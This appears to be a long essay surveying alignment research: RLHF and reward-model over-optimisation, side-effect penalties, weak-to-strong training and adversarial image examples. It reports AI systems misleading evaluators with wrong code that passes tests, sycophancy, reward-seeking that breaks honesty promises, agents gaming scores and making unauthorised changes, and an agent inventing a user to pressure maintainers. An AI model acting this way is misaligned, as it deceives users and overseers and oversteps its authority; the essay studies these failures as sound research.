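Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment. They could teach a new behaviour, such as the backflip, with about an hour of a person's time. Atari games also let them check their results unusually well, because each game keeps its own score. They hid the score from the agent and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had played.

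Both parts of the link failed at least once even at this size. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons prevent this, because a person can see that the agent isn't scoring. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons would not have helped, since the people making them thought the hand was grasping the object. OpenAI instead added lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

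The method took longer to work on language. Christiano tried it on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. The first convincing results came with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model gave each summary a score, r. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference r(A) − r(B) was the predicted log odds that a labeller would prefer summary A to summary B.

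Unlike a game, a summary has no hidden score to check against, so the researchers asked people again. 61% of the time, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to those written by the posts' own writers. The natural baseline, a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

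They then deliberately trained policies too hard against the reward model and showed people the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less. This directly tested whether the reward model could still predict human choices when policies were heavily optimized against it, and its builders ran the test while the method was still improving.

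*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, extended the method from one task to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers whose choices were not used in training had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few people.

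One of the paper's other checks came out too favourable. Its acknowledgements thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the three people behind TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic scoring of that benchmark overstated the gains. (Scores on benchmarks of human preference also tend to follow models' general ability.)

Each of these projects compared its proxy with human judgement, but the comparison changed over time. In 2017, researchers could check the agent's behaviour against a score that did not depend on anyone's opinion. By 2022, they relied on human opinion for both the training signal and most of the checking. Asking more people can show that a reward model predicts their preferences incorrectly, but it can't show that their judgements are wrong.

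### How hard to push a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured how much one can train against a roughly correct reward model before its errors take over. Having people grade outputs at every stage would have been very expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human graders. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

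They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs the new policy produces. If a policy used to give each of four answers a quarter of the time and now always gives one of them, the KL is log 4, or 1.39. The equations use d, the square root of the KL, which is 1.18 here.

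The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n: the policy writes n answers, and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, no better than before optimisation. The reward model's own score can keep rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score might think the policy at d = 8 was much better than the one at d = 2, even though their true rewards are equal.

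These constants were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to every question. Since a decline did appear in an experiment, the real constants must make it start with far fewer answers.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4.

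Two of the findings bear on scale-up. First, larger policies performed better and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. Their true reward also peaked at about the same KL, so size alone did not make a policy over-optimise a given reward model sooner. Second, a common safeguard, a penalty in the reward for moving away from the starting policy, raised the reward model's score at any given KL but brought no measurable gain in true reward.

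Later researchers found the same pattern under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that newer methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fits their results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

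More labels help, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. If the comparisons are the limit, going from 20,000 of them to a million raises log M from 9.9 to 13.8, and performance by only about 18%. The experiments behind this law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97–99% of the variation.

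The three studies are solid work on the first part of the link, whether a reward model keeps predicting its judge's ratings. But the judge in each was a model, either a gold reward model or GPT-4. If the judge rates a persuasive wrong answer highly, the curves show that rating as true reward.

### Answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, tested the other part. People judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on programming problems and questions about long passages. The researchers knew the right answers, and the people had three to ten minutes for each question or problem.

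RLHF made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. After training, the model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

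The model became misleading without anyone intending it. Earlier studies had often trained models to mislead on purpose, for example with rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues found that detecting such deliberate deception was a poor benchmark for methods meant to catch the unintended kind. The time limit matters, since people with an hour for each program would have caught more errors. But paid labellers also work under time limits, and companies now give models tasks that can take a skilled person a day or more.

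A much larger demonstration followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the new reward had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

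Before the release, the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The testers' check against the original failure had given roughly the right answer, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The episode is stronger evidence against quick approval ratings than against careful comparisons by trained labellers, because the main reward had been limiting the sycophancy.

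Sycophancy can also arise without rewards for human approval. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Training never rewarded agreement itself, but agreeing with the hint had often coincided with answering correctly.

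Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off from the output, the change in its average level in one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). If a training step multiplies the probability of the agreeing answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.55 − 0.50, or 0.05, and agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The equation does not depend on why the agreeing answers did better.

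### Siding with the grader

A model can pick up sycophancy as a habit, without an internal representation of anyone's approval. It would be more worrying if a model learned what its grader rewards and optimized for that. Such a model would look perfect whenever the grader rewarded what the developers wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. They used training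 rather than a prompt because a capable model might have recognised a prompt as a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

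The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

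None of these versions was the o3 that the public used. The reward in the documents also came from an automatic grader, not from a model of human preferences, so the study isn't a direct test of RLHF. It does test the assumption, shared by RLHF, that a policy trained on a judge's scores will adopt the goals the judge is meant to protect.

The result may not hold for every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training with automatically checkable rewards. It may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's methods. A single replication by one person is not enough to decide between these explanations.

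Theorists have begun to study when a trait like reward-seeking should spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough diversity, the trait becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start. A habit that earns reward in one environment earns none in the next, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment. If that is right, training on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing, could make reward-seeking worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

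### What the research was for

Christiano defended the early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had expected from the start that simple versions would run into trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well only until it could do serious harm. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. The basic method had to work before others would study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same machinery.

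Critics replied that the method mainly made AI products usable. One of them argued in the discussion of the post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had drawn the equivalent of $10 billion of investment into AI capabilities. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. Their views moved closer during the exchange. By the end, Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

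The main factual dispute between Christiano and the critic is whether imitation would have done as well. The summarisation results favour the critic, since a model trained on preferences beat a much larger one trained by imitation. But Christiano had seen only modest differences between versions of GPT-3.5 trained in the two ways. The answer also affects what we can infer from the method's survival about its value for safety, because companies would keep a technique that sells products whether or not it made those products safer.

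Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad. Christiano answered that RLHF also makes realistic examples of failure easier to produce, because researchers can train a model with a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. Wen and colleagues did almost exactly this a year later. His defence has held up well on this point, because much of what researchers know about misled judges comes from building RLHF systems and observing how they fail.

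The defence is weaker on timing. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and only started to work with later models, so researchers could have waited. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. RLHF grew quickly, while the methods meant to make up for its weaknesses lagged behind.

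By late 2026, Christiano was far more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for actually helping. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it invented a second user to persuade them that the request was reasonable.

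The forecast also rests on the speed of recent progress and on poor security at AI companies, so it doesn't measure how well preference learning works. Christiano's expectations for better graders are more relevant. In an interview that month, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

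By the standard set out earlier, learning from human preferences is fruitful. Developers use it, and the research on over-optimisation and misled judges is directly relevant to current systems. It also scaled, in the sense that people continued to approve of what larger models trained this way produced. Over the same period, however, approval became a less reliable sign of good work. Model size was probably not the direct cause, since Gao and colleagues found that larger policies over-optimised no more than smaller ones. The tasks had become harder to judge. Anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but few people can tell in ten minutes whether a long program is correct.

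## Results that stayed small: side-effect penalties and weak-to-strong training

Side-effect penalties and weak-to-strong training had encouraging early results, as preference learning did, but neither has moved into commercial systems the way preference learning has. This doesn't mean that both ideas failed. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show that side-effect penalties fail, and the one clear disappointment in weak-to-strong training concerns a single method.

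### Measuring damage without a list of forbidden objects

To use the side-effect penalty, β · d, a designer must choose a comparison state and a way to measure distance from it. Krakovna and colleagues found that some natural choices make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

Comparing everything with the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. The designer could instead compare the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted, which solves the sushi problem but causes another. In one test world, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses reward for it at every step. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the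 vase back on the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this world, and agents with several versions of the penalty scored 0.

The remedy compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo its work. The method also simulates what would happen next if the agent stopped acting, to catch delayed damage from actions such as putting a vase on the belt.

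For the distance, one could measure how hard it is to get back to the comparison state. But any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

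S is the set of all possible states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The formula averages the losses in R over all states and ignores gains.

An experiment compared relative reachability with a simpler measure in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it later. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Suppose the grid has 100 states, and the downward push makes 60 of them unreachable and the rightward push makes 10 unreachable. Relative reachability gives distances of 0.6 and 0.1, so a suitable penalty weight β makes the longer route better.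 The simpler measure gives 1 for both because it only checks whether a push can be exactly reversed, so the agent takes the short route. In the experiment, relative reachability led to nearly perfect behaviour, while the simpler measure scored 0.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is the summed change in what the agent could achieve:

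PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s). SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the grid with the box, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing on this step. Pushing the box into the corner changes these values to 4, 6 and 2, so the penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.4, and multiplying by the experiments' default λ of 0.67 reduces the agent's reward by 0.27. Pushing the box to the right changes the values to 9, 7 and 4, so the penalty is 2 and the reward falls by only 0.07.

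Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve anything on the auxiliary goals. It therefore receives the full penalty of 0.67, which leaves it with 0.33. If ordinary steps carry no penalty, the short route earns 0.06 in total and the safe route 0.26. With λ above 1, the penalty for finishing would exceed the reward, and Turner and colleagues found that their agents never finished in that case.

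In this example, the agent is also penalised when one of the values rises from 6 to 7. The penalty counts gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch makes it far more able to achieve them. A penalty that counted only losses would not apply to that gain.

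The auxiliary goals can be random because breaking equipment makes many goals harder at once, so it probably also affects the goal the designers should have specified but didn't. Five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, each with one possible side effect: trapping a box, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary agent caused the first three. The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided all five, and relative reachability avoided all but disabling the off-switch and putting back the vase.

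The comparison is better evidence about design choices than about which idea is better. It tested a version of relative reachability that still used the comparison state in which the agent had never acted, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their design choices. Their successful agent also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because the consequences of disabling the switch came too late for it to count.

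Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each world, keeping the value that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. This is reasonable for showing that a penalty can work, but a real designer would not have such a score, and anyone who did could train on it directly.

### From dozens of states to billions

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a number for every pair of states. A world with 50 states has 2,500 pairs, and one with a billion states has 10¹⁸. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact measure was not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a representative sample of states.

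*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provided a harder test. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells, and a small disturbance can keep spreading after the agent leaves. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents that did their tasks well but caused large side effects, which gave later researchers something to improve on.

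*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

The method used a single auxiliary goal, which nobody designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from any situation, and then trained on its real task with the penalty.

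The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a much simpler method, which penalises every difference from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects left | Reward | The simpler penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
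| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, even less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

On tasks where little changes by itself, the simpler penalty was at least competitive at preventing damage. It failed when cells appeared at random, because the agent then lost reward for changes it had not made. Attainable utility preservation still worked there, which is the best evidence that the more complicated method improves on the simpler one.

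The exact percentages are less dependable. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, not 28%. Results varied with the randomly generated worlds, and the researchers tested each agent in the worlds where it had trained. Training on more worlds tended to increase side effects, though they stayed below the unpenalised agent's. Four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, whereas extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. The researchers could not explain why.

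The penalty therefore still worked when the environments grew from dozens of states to billions. But those environments were all games, and no single experiment needed more than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### What became of the penalties

Work on side effects continued for a while. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed rewarding agents for keeping future tasks possible. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged that the early results looked promising for some kinds of side effect but that important problems remained.

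One such problem, which Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed, is that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The designer needs a better default, such as following the road, but it is hard to define one that works for every task.

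The researchers then moved on from side-effect penalties. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) called attainable utility preservation "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still thought it was cool that it worked in complicated environments. He wrote that he should have stopped working on such penalties much earlier. He had stayed with clearly bounded problems because they were comfortable and he enjoyed proving theorems, and had avoided the harder-to-face work of figuring out how the whole alignment problem fits together. Another researcher who had left the topic agreed that the penalties were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion.

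This is a candid description of how a tool-driven problem can hold someone's attention. But Turner also wrote that he had no specific new objections to the older approaches when he lost hope in them. His judgement deserves some weight because he spent years on the method, but he did not report that a larger experiment had gone badly.

By then, the technology was changing too. The penalties were designed for an agent that learns what matters only from its reward, so anything the designer leaves out has no value to it. Language-model agents take instructions in words, and their training text contains a lot about what people want. If asked to move a box, such an agent probably doesn't need a mathematical penalty to represent that its owner wants to keep the vase. It can still do damage by misunderstanding the request or overlooking a consequence.

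Such damage is common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised. Agents made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the requested goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4% when the request was clear and the difficulty lay in how the task was set up. The problem was worse when an action in one tool affected another.

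The benchmark scores an action by whether the user permitted it, whereas relative reachability scores it by what remains possible afterwards. An email sent at the user's request can't be undone, but the agent was right to send it. If the agent moves a colleague's meeting without asking, it has overstepped, even though anyone can move the meeting back. Relative reachability could easily penalise the email more. More computing power would not fix this, because the method's distance measures the wrong thing for office work.

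Some of the old design may still be useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the form of Turner's penalty to language-model agents, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. That makes side-effect penalties a mixed case, but barely, because the scores in gridworlds and SafeLife never came with evidence about damage outside simulations.

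### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong training used large language models from the start, so it did not face the same change of technology. If a highly capable model writes a million lines of complicated code, no person can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

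They trained three models for each task. First, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with all its mistakes. Then they trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this last result the ceiling. The measure, performance gap recovered, is

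PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite the weak labels. PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, although the student gains only one percentage point instead of ten.

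A student could learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether that code follows the instructions. The labels then only have to bring out knowledge the model already has.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 standard language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. Students consistently beat their supervisors. When a model about as good as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. With an extra term in the training loss that rewarded confident predictions,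 it recovered nearly 80%. This term can help the student keep an answer it is confident in when the supervisor's label is wrong.

No single method worked everywhere. In chess, the best results came from bootstrapping, in which the weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. On ChatGPT preferences, ordinary training on weak labels did particularly poorly. Further training on the text without labels helped, but left the student far from the ceiling. The preference result was the least encouraging of the three and the most relevant, because developers would need a reward model to supervise a stronger system. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and described their own methods as proofs of concept.

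The researchers also explained why even good results might not carry over to superhuman models. Besides the risk that future models will copy human errors more readily, they noted that GPT-4's training data already contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so a weak supervisor only had to bring out behaviour the model had seen. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work, so superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out. People's mistakes may also differ in kind from those of small models. And the researchers could check their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no such answers.

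*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. If the student trains for too long, it will also fit the weak model's mistakes.

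### Letting AI agents raise the score

Performance gap recovered is an unusually convenient measure because a computer can calculate it without human judgement, and with small models each training run takes less than two hours. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to test whether AI agents could do weak-to-strong research themselves.

Their weak model had half a billion parameters and their strong one four billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

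On the original measure, this nearly solves the problem. The researchers then tested how far the gains carried over, starting with other subjects. They applied two of the agents' ideas to checking maths answers and computer programs, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code.

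The more demanding test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The researchers chose another of the agents' successful methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Before any training, the method prompts the strong model to choose between answers, using several wordings and both answer orders. It also estimates how reliable the weak model is on different kinds of examples. It then combines the two models' answers into corrected labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model.

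A simplified calculation shows how the correction works. Suppose the weak model prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model is undecided and gives A a 50% chance, the same calculation gives 0.60, and the weak model's label stands. The method can correct mistakes only where the strong model has a clear preference.

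On Sonnet 4, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found the model's initial preferences on the production data too weak to correct many labels. They suspected they had asked for those preferences badly, because they had required an immediate choice between A and B. They had not tried letting the model reason first. They also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to discover them.

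Some of the agents' exploits had nothing to do with weak supervision. On the maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the programming problems, they worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups were right more often. The researchers used the chat data for the main competition because it was harder to game. Even there, unlimited scoring attempts let agents try many random seeds and keep those that happened to score well.

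In an August 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, automated researchers had to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, without making the model less capable. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the improvement also appeared in a separate audit that used long conversations. These results are more encouraging about automated research than about the original measure, since the agents were no longer trying to recover a performance gap. The 4.5-fold increase is also far smaller than the jump at which the earlier method failed.

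Weak-to-strong training is also a mixed case. It gave researchers a way to study experimentally a problem they had discussed mostly in theory, and they still use it. But a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.97 on small models turned out to be poor evidence about a production model, and even a high score on a production model would not show whether people could replace the weak model as supervisor.

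### Failed, untested or overtaken

A promising result may never appear in large systems for at least three reasons. Someone may have tried the method at scale and found that it failed. Nobody may have tried it. Or the technology may have changed, so that the setting the method was built for no longer matters much. Only a failed test counts directly against the idea, and even that test may have covered only part of it.

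One way to correct labels failed in the production run on Sonnet 4. That failure doesn't refute the broader claim that strong models can outperform weak supervisors, which Burns and colleagues had observed in models of very different sizes. The claim remains untested in the case that prompted the research, where the supervisors are people and the student is better than they are.

Exact relative reachability compares pairs of states, and large environments have too many pairs for this to be practical, so no large experiment was needed to rule it out. This counts against the algorithm but not against the aim of preserving options, which attainable utility preservation pursued with much less computation. There are no reports of attainable utility preservation failing in a large model, but it was not tested in one, and language-model agents then replaced the agents it was meant to restrain.

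A lack of tests is still weak evidence against a method, since researchers usually follow up on ideas they expect to work, but their choices also depend on funding, fashion and new technology. Treating an abandoned method as refuted risks overlooking parts that still work. Overman and Bayati, for example, reused the comparison with a safe default from a side-effect penalty first tested in a gridworld containing a box.

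## Attacks that tested the proxy: robustness to small image changes

Few people tried to break side-effect penalties, but for years new defences against small image changes were broken by other researchers soon after they appeared. If attacks like these were enough to keep a machine-learning version of a safety problem useful, this one should have done very well.

The original worry covered any input that someone might find that a model gets wrong. Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy on a test set, which doesn't show how it performs when someone searches for such inputs. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that they can be easy to find. They slightly altered the pixels of images that a leading classifier labelled correctly, and the classifier then gave different labels, although most people could see no difference. An input designed to cause a mistake is called an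 adversarial example. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is.

### At most 8 out of 255

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. In the most common version of the reformulation, an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, and the model must still give the right label.

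This rule makes testing easy because nobody has to look at the altered images. If a photograph shows a frog, researchers assume that every image within the limit does too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced this kind of test, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

A made-up classifier with only three pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, shows how an attack works. It computes

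s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

and answers "bird" if s is positive and "bicycle" if not. A picture of a bird has the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so s is 0.1 and the answer is right. The attacker may move each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. Lowering x₁, raising x₂ and lowering x₃ all reduce s, so the attacker does all three by the full amount. Together they reduce s by (2 + 3 + 1) × 0.031, or 0.19. The score is now −0.09, and the classifier answers "bicycle".

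For other models, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel to make the model's answer worse. The one-step attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the correct label and ε is the limit, here 8/255.

The attack works because many tiny changes all move the model's score in the same direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier gave each value a weight of 1 or −1, an attacker who changed every value by 8/255 could shift the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 2. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

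Deep networks aren't linear, so the best direction changes as the image does. The usual attack on them, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* turned this attack into a way of training. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

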